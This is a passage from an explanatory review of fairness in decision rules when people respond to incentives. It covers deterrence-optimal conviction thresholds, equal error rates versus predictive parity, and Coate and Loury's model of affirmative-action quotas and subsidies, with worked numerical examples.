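Convicting people with a given signal raises Δ if that signal is more common among the guilty and lowers Δ if it is more common among the innocent. The best rule therefore convicts whenever f_c(s) ≥ f_i(s). Higher signals are always stronger evidence of guilt, so this rule is a threshold on the signal.

Nothing in this calculation depends on H. The groups may differ greatly in their opportunities and crime rates, but if their signals have the same distributions, the best threshold is the same for both, and so are the error rates. This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper. (If a little more deterrence would change nobody's mind, other rules do equally well, and the equal-error rule is one of several.)

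Suppose that innocent people's signals follow a bell curve centred on 0 and guilty people's signals follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 0.5, so that is the best threshold. The adjudicator convicts 69 per cent of the guilty and 31 per cent of the innocent, and responsiveness is 0.383. Remark 3.2 in the paper misprints the true positive rate at a threshold T as F(T), the share of guilty people with signals below T. It should be 1 − F(T).

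### One standard of proof for everyone

It might seem fairer to convict everyone whose probability of guilt exceeds the same threshold. The adjudicator would calculate this probability, the posterior, by starting from the crime rate in the person's group and updating it using the signal. If crime rates are fixed, a common posterior threshold gives the most accurate verdicts. It usually requires different signal thresholds for different groups, because someone from a group with less crime needs stronger evidence to reach the same posterior.

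Suppose crime rates are 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, and the adjudicator convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal needed to convict | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Guilty people convicted | 19% | 54% |
| Innocent people convicted | 3% | 18% |
| Responsiveness | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Both groups now face weaker deterrence than the 0.383 under the common signal threshold. A criminal in group A has a four in five chance of going free. An innocent person in group B is six times as likely to be convicted as one in group A. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate carries information about its members, but no individual can control it. Giving that rate more weight in a verdict makes the verdict depend less on what the person did.

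A common posterior threshold doesn't achieve predictive parity either. In this example, 61 per cent of convictions are correct in group A and 66 per cent in group B. The two differ because predictive parity concerns everyone the adjudicator convicts, while the threshold concerns only borderline cases.

Regulators often test for discrimination by comparing outcomes in borderline cases. Jung and colleagues note that these cases are hard to identify, because a police officer may have reacted to something that isn't in the file. They consider equal error rates easier to test. But they are easier only if the regulator can find out who was really guilty, including among people who went free. This is often impossible, as it is to find out whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

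### Whether people respond, and whether the court keeps its word

The result requires that some people know the rule and weigh the risk of conviction, but H can also include people who would never commit a crime and people who always would. If everyone belonged to one of these last two types, no rule would affect crime, and the adjudicator might as well aim for accurate verdicts with a common posterior threshold. The choice between the two thresholds therefore depends on how strongly the rule deters people. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on that.

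The signal must also come from the conduct the adjudicator is judging. This condition fits a trial better than a risk score such as COMPAS, which predicts future conduct, so a defendant can't lower today's score by deciding not to reoffend next year.

Commitment is hard for a court. By the time of the verdict, the crime has either happened or not, so a court that cares only about today's cases has no reason to ignore what it knows about the group. Under the common signal threshold of 0.5, it must convict a member of group A with a signal of 0.6, who is 22 per cent likely to be guilty, but acquit a member of group B with a signal of 0.4, who is 38 per cent likely to be guilty.

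Suppose the court switches to the posterior threshold of 50 per cent to try to get every verdict right. Suppose also that crime falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of responsiveness. In the next round, crime rises from 20 to 42 per cent in group A and from 40 to 43 per cent in group B. The court then updates its beliefs about group A and convicts its members on weaker evidence. Crime there falls to 22 per cent, and the court becomes lenient again. The swings around a crime rate of about 30 per cent get smaller over time. In group B, the rate settles at 42 per cent. Both groups end up with more crime than if the court had kept the common signal threshold.

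### Least crime as the aim

The rule that minimises crime convicts 31 per cent of innocent people. If 20 per cent of group A are guilty, 64 per cent of the people it convicts in that group are innocent. No criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt could use such a rule. The rule is this harsh because the adjudicator considers wrongful convictions only for their effect on deterrence.

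A fixed limit on wrongful convictions would preserve equal error rates. If the adjudicator may convict at most 5 per cent of innocent people in either group, the best threshold is 1.64 for both, and responsiveness falls to 0.21. But if the adjudicator weighs total wrongful convictions against total crimes, the best threshold depends on each group's crime rate, and the error rates will generally differ.

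An adjudicator that wants accurate verdicts would also choose a different rule, even if it took people's responses into account. Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, show that the most accurate rule is almost never the one that best encourages good conduct. At the threshold that deters most, a signal exactly at the threshold is equally common among guilty and innocent people. Because deterrence is at its peak there, raising the threshold slightly has almost no effect on the crime rate. It also frees the same small fraction of the guilty as of the innocent, which makes verdicts more accurate if most people are innocent and less accurate if most are guilty. The two aims therefore lead to the same threshold only if exactly half the group is guilty.

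The most accurate rule may even encourage bad conduct. In an example from *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025), people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and the decision-maker uses a noisy signal to decide whom to reward. The signals follow the same bell curves as before, centred on 1 for people who comply and on 0 for everyone else. The reward is worth 4, and the cost of complying averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without any reward, only the 16 per cent of people whose cost is negative would comply.

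| Who gets the reward | Share who comply | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Signals above 0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| Signals above −0.26 | 91% | 85% |
| Nobody | 16% | 84% |
| Signals below −1.55 | 7% | 87% |

The threshold of 0.5 leads to the most compliance, but the rule in the last row is the most accurate. That rule rewards 6 per cent of people who don't comply and fewer than 1 per cent of those who do. Complying therefore reduces a person's chance of a reward, so hardly anyone complies, and the decision-maker can be right nearly every time by rejecting almost everyone. If the groups' costs or signals differ, a decision-maker aiming for accuracy might encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in the other.

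Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call such rules negatively responsive. For a yes-or-no signal that is correct with probability φ, they write responsiveness as

(δ₁ + δ₀ − 1)(2φ − 1),

where δ₁ and δ₀ are the chances that the decision follows a positive and a negative signal. If the signal is correct 80 per cent of the time and the decision follows it 90 per cent of the time, responsiveness is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the decision follows the signal only 30 per cent of the time, responsiveness is −0.24, and bad conduct improves a person's chances. At 50 per cent it is zero, and the rule has no more effect on behavior than having no rule at all.

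In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty also identify which aims never lead a decision-maker to discourage compliance. Whatever it decides about a person, the decision-maker must be at least as well off if that person complied as if they didn't. It also must not prefer the wrong decision both for people who complied and for people who didn't. A decision-maker that aims only for accuracy fails the first condition, because when it rejects someone, it is better off if that person didn't comply. A lender that gains from good loans, loses from bad ones and gets nothing from rejections meets both conditions. If that lender looked ahead and could commit to a rule, it would never choose one that made people less likely to repay than they would be without it.

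If people can also cheat, by imitating compliance at a lower cost, a single threshold may not be the most accurate rule. In another of the paper's examples, the best threshold is 61 per cent accurate, while rejecting only people with middling signals, between −0.04 and 1.28, is 62 per cent accurate. This rule also reduces cheating from 35 to 21 per cent, because some people who would have cheated now have a reasonable chance of a reward if they do nothing.

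### If the police search one group more

So far the adjudicator has seen a signal from everyone. In practice, courts mostly see people whom the police have stopped or investigated, and the police may not treat groups equally. Jung and colleagues therefore add police who can inspect only a limited number of people. If the police inspect a share θ of a group, its crime rate becomes H(θΔ), because only people they inspect can be convicted.

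Each officer wants as many successful inspections as possible, and so searches wherever crime is more common. This continues until crime rates are equal. The adjudicator anticipates this behavior when setting the rule. According to Theorem 4.1, the best rule still has equal error rates, but only among the people the police inspect. The same is true if the adjudicator also controls the police.

Even when these rates are equal, innocent people in the two groups can face very different risks of conviction. Suppose that the groups are the same size, that the police can inspect half of all people, and that crime again falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of responsiveness. If the police inspected everyone, the crime rate would be 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. With their limited capacity, they inspect 24 per cent of group A and 76 per cent of group B, and both groups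 have a crime rate of 49 per cent. The court convicts 31 per cent of the innocent people it sees from each group. But the overall chance of being convicted is 23 per cent for an innocent member of group B and 7 per cent for one of group A.

In this example, the unequal searches don't reduce crime any more than equal ones would. If the police inspected half of each group, crime would be 39 per cent in group A and 59 per cent in group B, and the average would still be 49 per cent. Theorem 4.2 covers cases where the groups' response curves have the same shape but one is shifted. The police's choice then minimises total crime if each further inspection deters fewer people than the last, but maximises it if each deters more. In the second case, concentrating inspections on one group would lead to less crime.

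In this model, Jung and colleagues define a successful inspection as one with a signal above the threshold, but then use the share of guilty people as the success rate. When error rates are equal, the police would choose the same group under either measure. But the proof of Theorem 4.1 also compares rules with unequal error rates, under which the police could find more crime in one group and get more convictions in the other.

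### If the evidence is better for one group

The signal may also be more reliable for one group than for the other. The adjudicator still does best by making responsiveness as high as possible in each group. By Theorem 5.1, if the highest possible responsiveness is the same in both groups, the best rule gives them equal responsiveness, though it may not give them equal error rates.

For example, a test might flag 90 per cent of guilty people and 50 per cent of innocent people in group A, but only 50 and 10 per cent in group B. Convicting everyone the test flags gives a responsiveness of 0.4 in both groups, the highest possible. But an innocent person in group A is then five times as likely to be convicted as one in group B. The adjudicator can equalise the error rates by sometimes ignoring the test at random. At best, it then convicts 64 per cent of the guilty and 36 per cent of the innocent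 in each group, which reduces responsiveness to 0.29. So equal incentives don't always mean equal treatment of the innocent, and achieving both leads to more crime.

The evidence may also be better for one group overall. Suppose guilty people's signals are centred on 1 in group A and 2 in group B, while innocent people's signals are centred on 0 in both.

| Requirement | Responsiveness in A | Responsiveness in B |
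|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Equal false positive rates (31%) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Equal responsiveness | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Equalising only the false positive rates sacrifices little deterrence in group B. Equalising both error rates means discarding group B's better evidence until it is no more useful than group A's. Theorem 5.3 gives the condition for equal false positive rates to be better than equal responsiveness, however people respond. When the group with weaker evidence has its best threshold and the other group's threshold is set to give the same false positive rate, the other group must have a higher true positive rate. This always holds if the groups' signals follow the same type of curve, such as the bell curve, and differ only in location, spread and the effect of guilt. In these cases, equalising only the true positive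 rates is also better than equalising responsiveness.

Jung and colleagues suggest using their result as a diagnostic. If people respond to a rule and its error rates are unequal, either the rule doesn't minimise crime or something earlier in the process differs between the groups, such as policing or the quality of evidence. In the second case, they advise looking at the source of the difference before imposing equal error rates on the final decision.

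### Satisfying both tests by changing the consequences

When groups have different base rates of crime or qualification, equal error rates conflict with predictive parity. If people respond to the decision rule, a decision-maker could try to use it to equalize the base rates. But equal error rates make the rule equally responsive to behavior in each group, and people with different opportunities will still respond to it differently. Penn and Patty (2026) therefore let the decision-maker change the net benefit of a favorable decision, which they call its stakes. They prove that the right stakes can always reconcile the two criteria.

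The method has two stages. The first equalises error rates by adding randomness. Suppose a test gives high scores to 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people in group A, but to 70 and 30 per cent in group B. In group B, the decision-maker accepts all high scorers and no one else. In group A, it randomly accepts five in six high scorers and one in six low scorers. The true positive rate is then 70 per cent and the false positive rate 30 per cent in both groups.

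In the second stage, the decision-maker sets each group's stakes so that the same share becomes qualified. Responsiveness is 0.4, so with stakes r, everyone whose cost is at most 0.4r invests. Suppose costs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 1 in group B. With stakes of 2.5 for group A and 5 for group B, 84 per cent of each group becomes qualified. The error rates are equal, and predictive parity holds too, since 93 per cent of acceptances are correct in both groups, but acceptance is worth twice as much to a member of group B.

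Penn and Patty add two criteria for judging such arrangements. Equal stakes requires that the same decision have the same consequences in every group. Aligned incentives requires that no group's qualification rate be lower with the rule than without it. Whether all four criteria can hold together depends on the groups' costs. The following cases adapt their examples to a responsiveness of 0.4. A negative cost means someone would become qualified even without an incentive from the rule.

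| Costs in group A | Costs in group B | Stakes for A and B | Qualified in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 2.5 and 5 | 84% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 5 and 5 | 84% |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | Mean −1, s.d. 1 | −5 and −5 | 16% |

In the first case, a smaller share of group B than of group A has costs below any given level, so equal stakes would always lead a smaller share of group B to invest. In the second, group A has more people with very low costs and more with very high ones, but the same share of each group has costs below 2. Stakes of 5 lead everyone with costs up to 2 to invest, and all four criteria hold. In the third, the shares are equal only at a cost of −2, so equal stakes must be negative, which makes acceptance a punishment. The qualification rate falls from 50 to 16 per cent in group A and from 84 to 16 per cent in group B, which violates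 aligned incentives. In general, the four criteria are compatible if and only if there is some cost of zero or more below which the two groups have equal shares.

Penn and Patty point out that this condition still holds when the groups' costs change slightly. But the stakes have to be right. In the second case, 69 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B would be qualified at stakes of 2.5, compared with 93 per cent of group A and 98 per cent of group B at stakes of 7.5. A decision-maker must know both groups' costs to set the right stakes, and an employer that has to pay the market wage can't choose its stakes freely.

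Unequal stakes also undermine one reason for wanting equal error rates. In their 2023 paper, Patty and Penn prove that if there are only two possible decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, equal error rates ensure that nobody would rather face the rule as a member of another group. Predictive parity gives the same guarantee for people who already have their decisions, provided that being thought qualified is worth the same in every group. But in the first case in the table, every member of group A would prefer group B's stakes, even though the error rates are equal. The 2023 paper also concludes that equal error rates and predictive parity still conflict when behavior responds to the rule. The 2026 paper shows that this isn't always true, because the conflict disappears whenever the rule leads to equal qualification rates.

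Governments already attach different consequences to the same decision, for example through fines that rise with income. Stakes that depended directly on race or sex would be much harder to justify. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) proposes steering the population over time until conflicting group fairness criteria become compatible. Penn and Patty describe this approach as relying on the groups coming to respond in the same way. Penn and Patty's method assumes that differences in costs and evidence persist, so the unequal stakes may have to persist too.

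## How quotas, separate thresholds and subsidies change the reason to invest

A quota is a more familiar remedy than unequal stakes. It requires an employer to give good jobs to the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes an example from the late 1960s, when building contractors in Philadelphia had to state how many minority workers they would hire. The goal was for each trade to eventually match the area's workforce, which was 30 per cent black.

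In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) used a model to show that a quota can permanently end employers' stereotypes about minority workers, but can also make them worse and have to stay in place indefinitely. Supporters often hope for the first outcome, expecting that employers will see what minority workers can do and drop their stereotypes, so that the quota can be temporary.

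### How a low opinion confirms itself

In their model, two groups of workers, A and B, have the same range of investment costs. An employer gives each worker either a basic job or a demanding one, which pays an extra w. The employer gains V from a qualified worker in the demanding job and loses L on an unqualified one. It can't see who has invested, only each worker's group and test score. Qualified workers tend to score higher.

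Let q be the share of a group that the employer believes to be qualified, and let f_q(s) and f_u(s) be the densities of the score s among qualified and unqualified workers. Promoting a worker with score s is worthwhile if

q × f_q(s) × V ≥ (1 − q) × f_u(s) × L.

The lowest score that satisfies this is the employer's standard for the group, so an employer who expects fewer of the group's members to invest sets a higher standard. Workers know the standard and invest if w times the rule's responsiveness exceeds their cost of investing. The employer's belief is self-confirming if the share who invest equals the share the employer expected.

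This example uses figures from a footnote in the paper. Workers take a test that they can pass, fail or get an unclear result on. Seventy per cent of qualified workers pass, and the rest get an unclear result. Twenty per cent of unqualified workers get an unclear result, and the rest fail. V is 2, L is 3, w is 0.7, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer always promotes workers who pass. It also promotes those with unclear results if it believes that more than half of their group is qualified.

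If the employer is lenient about unclear results, responsiveness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and 56 per cent of the group invest. If it is strict, responsiveness is 0.7, and 49 per cent invest. An employer that expects more of group A to be qualified, and is therefore lenient with A and strict with B, will find that its expectations are correct. The gap in qualifications is only seven points, but 65 per cent of group A and 34 per cent of group B get the demanding job.

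The employer would also gain from being lenient to both groups, since it would then have more qualified workers to choose from. But no single employer can increase the number of qualified workers by being lenient, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet. A regulator could require employers to treat equal scores equally, but enforcing this would require it to see everything the employer sees, including impressions from interviews. Coate and Loury assume the regulator sees only who gets which job, so it can enforce a quota but not equal treatment.

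### When the quota can end, and when it can't

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the regulator requires equal promotion rates. The employer first promotes members of group B with unclear results, losing 0.05 per worker, which raises group B's promotion rate to 59 per cent. It then closes the remaining gap by turning down members of group A with unclear results, because this loses 0.28 per worker, while promoting members of group B who failed would lose 3 per worker.

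The next batch of group B faces a lenient standard, and 56 per cent invest. Group A's rate dips to 54 per cent and then recovers. After a few rounds, about 56 per cent of each group are qualified. The employer would then promote both groups at the same rate even without the quota, so the regulator can abolish it.

Suppose that group A makes up 950 of every 1,000 workers. To narrow the gap by two percentage points, the employer can promote one more member of group B or 19 fewer members of group A. The employer loses 3 by promoting one worker who failed and 5.3 by turning down 19 with unclear results. It therefore doesn't change how it promotes group A, and it promotes about one in seven of the group B members who failed.

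This gives people in group B a better chance of promotion without investing, so fewer of them invest. The employer then has to promote more of those who fail to match group A's rate, which discourages investment further. The process settles when 44 per cent of group B are qualified and the employer promotes just over a fifth of those who fail.

| | Group A | Group B before the quota | Group B under the quota |
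|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers promoted | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Unqualified workers promoted | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Responsiveness | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qualification rate | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| All workers promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The employer has a lower opinion of group B than before the quota, and that opinion is still accurate. If the regulator abolishes the quota, the employer goes back to the strict standard, and group B's promotion rate falls back to about a third.

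The quota can even create a stereotype. Suppose 55 per cent of group B is qualified at the start. Without the quota, the group would face a lenient standard and its qualification rate would reach 56 per cent in the next round. With the quota, the employer makes up the small difference by promoting a few workers who failed, and the rate drifts down to 44 per cent.

Members of group B are still better off under this quota, because their average extra pay, minus the cost of investing, rises from 0.12 to 0.36. The employer's earnings per member of group B fall from 0.69 to 0.26. It earns 0.86 per member of group A, but the model assumes that fair-hiring laws stop it from refusing to deal with members of group B.

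### What decides between the two outcomes

A quota always ends the stereotype if raising the standard always reduces promotions, even after workers respond. Groups with equal promotion rates must then face the same standard, so they invest equally. The example doesn't meet this condition. If the employer lowers the standard by promoting a tenth of those who fail, investment drops from 56 to 50 per cent, and the overall promotion rate falls slightly, from 64.8 to 64.3 per cent. Promoting more of them eventually raises the rate again, so two different standards can produce the same promotion rate.

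With evenly spread costs, the condition holds if fewer than half of workers would invest even under the standard that encourages them most. It also holds if the test is uninformative enough that the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones. But the condition isn't necessary, because the quota worked for groups of equal size with the same test and costs as in the case where it failed.

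Coate and Loury warn that a quota could end the stereotype by lowering the employer's opinion of group A rather than raising its opinion of group B, which would leave both groups worse off. This could happen because treating both groups strictly, with 49 per cent of each qualified, also satisfies the quota and confirms the employer's beliefs.

Lowering a threshold can strengthen or weaken the reason to invest, depending on where the threshold starts. With the bell curves from the crime model, responsiveness peaks at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 raises responsiveness from 0.24 to 0.34, but lowering it from 0 to −0.5 reduces responsiveness from 0.34 to 0.24.

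The same logic applies if group B really has higher investment costs and the employer has no mistaken or self-confirming stereotype. According to Coate and Loury, a modest preference for group B then narrows the gap in qualifications if both standards start above the peak, and widens it if both start below. This suggests that preferences are less likely to weaken incentives in jobs where employers turn away many qualified applicants than in jobs where they accept nearly all of them.

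How quickly targets rise may matter too. Fang and Moro report that Coate and Loury, in a second 1993 paper, studied employers who are also prejudiced and found that gradually rising targets were more likely to remove disparities than an immediate demand for proportional numbers.

### Paying employers or rewarding workers

Instead of imposing a quota, a regulator could pay employers for each member of group B they promote, or pay a bonus to the promoted workers themselves. Either would be cheap in the example, because 49 per cent is close to the 50 per cent at which the employer becomes lenient. A payment of 0.10 to the employer would make it promote members of group B whose results are unclear. In the next batch, 56 per cent would be qualified, and the payments could stop. A bonus of 0.02 for workers would raise investment just above 50 per cent under the strict standard and lead to the same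 final result.

But a payment to the employer can be too large. If it exceeded 3, the employer would profit from promoting even unqualified workers. It would then promote everyone in group B, and nobody in the group would invest. Lenders also receive payments in the 2017 model of Kannan and his co-authors, but these can't weaken the incentive to invest, because that model treats applicants' merits as fixed.

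In Coate and Loury's more general model, where scores vary continuously, a small subsidy to employers or workers helps only while it lasts. A large subsidy to employers may lower their standard so far that fewer workers invest. A large bonus for workers also lowers the standard, but only because more workers invest, so it can end the stereotype. The regulator can then phase out the bonus. Coate and Loury therefore generally prefer to reward workers.

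They make an exception for the case where an employer never promotes anyone from group B. The bonus is then worthless, since nobody expects to receive it. A payment to the employer doesn't help either. If it is less than the loss on an unqualified worker, the employer still promotes nobody, and if it is more, the employer promotes everybody. They conclude that a quota seems to be the only way to make progress in this case.

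### If employers compete on wages

Coate and Loury keep wages fixed, so the quota can only help members of group B. Fang and Moro describe a model by Moro and Norman that partly reverses Coate and Loury's results. In it, firms compete for workers and set their pay.

To meet a quota, firms must promote members of group B whose scores are quite low, and they pay these workers according to the chance that they are qualified. Suppose a qualified worker produces 2 in the demanding job, and the last member of group B to get this job is 30 per cent likely to be qualified. That worker earns 0.6. In Moro and Norman's model, everyone in group B with a basic job earns 0.6 as well, even if they each produce 1. The quota therefore directly reduces pay in group B and strengthens the incentive to invest, because pay now depends more on the test score. The overall effect is uncertain, since wages also change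 as more people invest. A quota may eliminate the inequality or leave it in place, and it may make the group it was meant to help worse off.

Giving a group preferential access to jobs that don't reward skill more directly weakens its members' incentive to become skilled. Fang and Moro discuss a model by Fang and Norman, inspired by Malaysia, which gave Malays preferential access to well-paid public jobs from 1970. In the model, public jobs pay skilled and unskilled workers the same and are equally easy for both to get, so the better a group's chance of getting one, the less its members gain from becoming skilled. A group excluded from public jobs can end up with higher average earnings than the favored group, but only if the public wage is within a certain range and the skill test is right less than three quarters of the time.

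### A quota only for entry-level jobs

Foster and Vohra (1992) had drawn a more hopeful conclusion in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, using a model of employers and two classes of workers who differ only in their labels. They based their case for affirmative action on showing that the equilibrium with discrimination is Pareto inferior to one without it, meaning that moving to the second would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Coate and Loury's equilibria without a quota rank in the same way. But a quota won't necessarily lead to the better equilibrium, because it changes what employers do and can create a patronizing equilibrium.

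Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose a quota for temporary jobs, such as internships and traineeships, that leaves employers free to hire whomever they like for permanent jobs. In their model, the two groups have the same range of ability, but education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs.

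For example, suppose that ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a job is worth 1. Investing an amount x costs x × (1 − ability) in group A and twice as much in group B. The groups are equal in size, and firms have temporary jobs for 40 per cent of workers. If firms require the same investment from everyone, they require 1.875 and hire 53 per cent of group A and 27 per cent of group B. Under the quota, they require 2.5 from group A and 1.25 from group B, and hire the most able 40 per cent of each.

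Members of group B who get in may have less training at first, so fewer of them may be qualified. But more members of the group now have a chance to do good work. As the group's reputation improves, education becomes easier to get for its later members, who invest more. The two requirements move closer together until the quota no longer affects whom firms hire. Hu and Chen prove that the process reaches a unique stable state in which both groups have the same reputation.

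This quota avoids a patronizing equilibrium because firms can see how much each applicant has invested. Firms always reject anyone who falls short of the requirement, so lowering it never gives people a chance of getting in without investing. In Coate and Loury's model, the employer sees only an imperfect test. The more hopeful result therefore fits investments such as a degree better than effort at school, which Coate and Loury mention as something outsiders can't easily monitor. The result also depends on the groups' costs differing only because of reputation. If group B faced higher costs for some other reason, the quota would have to continue.

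Some members of group A lose their temporary jobs under the quota. In the example, these are the people between the top 40 and the top 53 per cent by ability. Hu and Chen show that the final state can still leave everyone at least as well off as hiring without a quota, if there is unmet demand for skilled workers and wages are at their maximum. They argue that the people the quota excludes would not have kept a skilled permanent job anyway. If demand is limited, more good workers push wages down, and the result no longer applies.

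In the talk notes *Bias and Diversity II*, Hu (2017) acknowledges that employers who offer temporary jobs bear the whole burden of this policy. There are also losses before the groups become equal, and until then hiring may not meet any common definition of fairness. The paper doesn't compare the quota with subsidies for investment, such as the American preschool programme Head Start.

### Separate rules for each group

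In Coate and Loury's model, the employer can hold a stereotype against group B only because it sets a separate standard for each group. But Liu and colleagues show that separate standards can also help if the same score means different things in different groups.

In the earlier example, with cut-offs of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2, a shared threshold led to qualification rates of either 50 per cent in group 1 and 31 per cent in group 2, or 20 and 50 per cent. With separate thresholds, the decision-maker assesses both groups perfectly, and 50 per cent of each become qualified. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules bring every group to its highest possible qualification rate. No group does worse than under a shared rule, and at least one group does better if no shared rule is perfect.

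When assessment is imperfect, using a separate rule for each group can trap a group that starts with a low rate of qualification. The employer in the earlier example used a lenient rule if more than half of applicants were qualified and a strict rule otherwise. The lenient rule led 70 per cent of people to become qualified, and the strict rule led 40 per cent to do so. Suppose its applicants now come from two equally large groups.

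| Starting rates in A and B | Final rates with a shared rule | Final rates with separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 70% and 70% | 70% and 40% |
| 55% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 70% and 40% |

In the first row, 55 per cent of all applicants are qualified, so a shared rule is lenient and group B benefits from group A's record. In the second, only 47.5 per cent are qualified, so a shared rule is strict and group B's record hurts group A. Separate rules leave group B at 40 per cent in both cases. A regulator choosing between the two policies therefore needs to know the groups' current qualification rates as well as how accurate the assessments are.

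### Making investment cheaper

A subsidy for investment, such as help with college tuition, makes investing worthwhile for more people. It doesn't change how a given rule treats qualified and unqualified people, so responsiveness stays the same.

Liu and colleagues apply this to the two groups with mirror-image features. In the earlier example, group 1's costs were four times group 2's, and the decision-maker always chose the rule that suited group 2. The table shows both groups' qualification rates with and without a subsidy that halves group 1's costs.

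| | Rule that suits group 1 | Rule that suits group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the subsidy | not an equilibrium | 5% and 60% |
| With the subsidy | 30% and 20% | 10% and 60% |

Group 1 does better than before in either equilibrium. But the subsidy alone won't make the decision-maker change its rule, because group 2 still has far more qualified people, so group 1's qualification rate rises only to 10 per cent and group 2's stays at 60. If something else led the decision-maker to switch, group 1's rate would triple to 30 per cent and group 2's would fall to 20. Liu and colleagues note that the advantaged group may be worse off, but suggest that the new equilibria are arguably more equitable.

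They also prove that when assessment is imperfect, cheaper investment always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, but that equilibrium may be unstable, so the process may never settle there. In their credit-score simulation, a very large subsidy for the Black group led to a cycle instead. Large subsidies for that group also reduced investment in the other groups.

### When the model assumes the response

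Other researchers assume how a person changes after being accepted or rejected, rather than modeling a decision to invest. According to the 2019 paper, Liu and co-authors showed in 2018 that fairness criteria designed for a single decision overlook its delayed impact on the welfare of disadvantaged groups.

Demographic parity requires a lender to accept the same share of each group, so whether it helps or harms group B can depend on the share of group A that the lender accepts. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 1 point, defaulting lowers it by 2, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Out of 100 applicants in group B, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 30 per cent chance. If the lender accepts only the best 20, the group's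 total score rises by an expected 14 points. If parity requires it to accept 50, the expected gain is 17 points. If it has to accept 70, because it accepts 70 per cent of group A, the group loses an expected 5 points.

The result also depends on how acceptance affects people, which can vary in the model of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose acceptance helps people, for instance by giving them experience. Qualified people stay qualified with a probability of 80 per cent if accepted and 60 per cent if rejected, while unqualified people become qualified with probabilities of 40 and 20 per cent. Then suppose acceptance makes people complacent, so that the figures for acceptance and rejection are swapped. The long-run qualification rates are as follows.

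| Share of the group accepted | If acceptance helps | If acceptance makes people complacent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 67% | 33% |

A quota that raises the acceptance rate from 30 to 50 per cent therefore adds seven points in one case and subtracts seven in the other. Responsiveness doesn't matter in this example, because only the number of acceptances does. If acceptance helps, accepting everyone produces the highest qualification rate, but in the models where people choose whether to invest, nobody invests if everyone is accepted. A job that trains its workers may have both effects, since it teaches skills to the people it hires and gives others less reason to learn them beforehand. Neither kind of model can show which effect is larger.

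*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) studies demographic parity using assumptions about how people respond, and reaches conclusions much like Coate and Loury's. The constraint may break an equality that would otherwise exist. In other cases it may restore equality, but at the risk that the groups end up less qualified.

Some recent work sets goals for qualifications instead of acceptance rates. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes qualification gain parity, which requires the average expected gain in qualification to be equal across groups over time. This rules out policies that help only one group, but it doesn't close existing gaps. If group A rises from 50 to 60 per cent and group B from 20 to 30, the gains are equal and the gap is still 30 percentage points. Valdrighi and colleagues' criteria include qualification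 parity, which requires groups to have equal qualification rates. That would close the gap, but a decision-maker that observes only accepted applicants' outcomes can't directly measure whether the rates are equal. Both goals can be met even if nobody improves, so a policy also needs a goal for the overall level of qualification.

The table below covers the models in which people choose whether to invest, and shows the effect on the disadvantaged group.

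| Constraint or policy | Effect on responsiveness | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates | Rises, and the constraint can end | The group faced too strict a standard, and the decision-maker complies without accepting people who fail |
| Equal acceptance rates | Falls, and the constraint must stay | The decision-maker complies by accepting people who fail, which is more likely if the group is small |
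| Equal acceptance for temporary jobs only | No chance of entry without investing | Employers can see investment, and a better reputation lowers its cost |
| Separate rule for each group | Rises to 1, or stays there | Some rule assesses each group perfectly |
| Separate rule for each group | May stay low | Assessment is imperfect and the group starts with a low qualification rate |
| Payment to employers per acceptance | Rises if the payment is moderate, falls to 0 if it covers the whole loss on an unqualified person | The employer had a self-confirming low opinion of the group |
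| Bonus for accepted workers | Can rise once more people invest and the employer relaxes a strict standard | The employer already accepts some members of the group |
| Subsidy for investment | Unchanged unless the decision-maker changes its rule | More people invest at the same responsiveness, but the process may not settle |

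## What people did when selection rules favoured their group

In Coate and Loury's model, a quota can end a stereotype or make it worse, so we can't tell from theory alone whether preferential rules reduce investment. Economists have tested this by having people play the model as a game for money, by paying schoolchildren to compete under different rules, and by studying changes in college admissions. In most of these studies, the favoured group invested more on average, but some of its most able members may have invested less.

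### Playing the quota model for money

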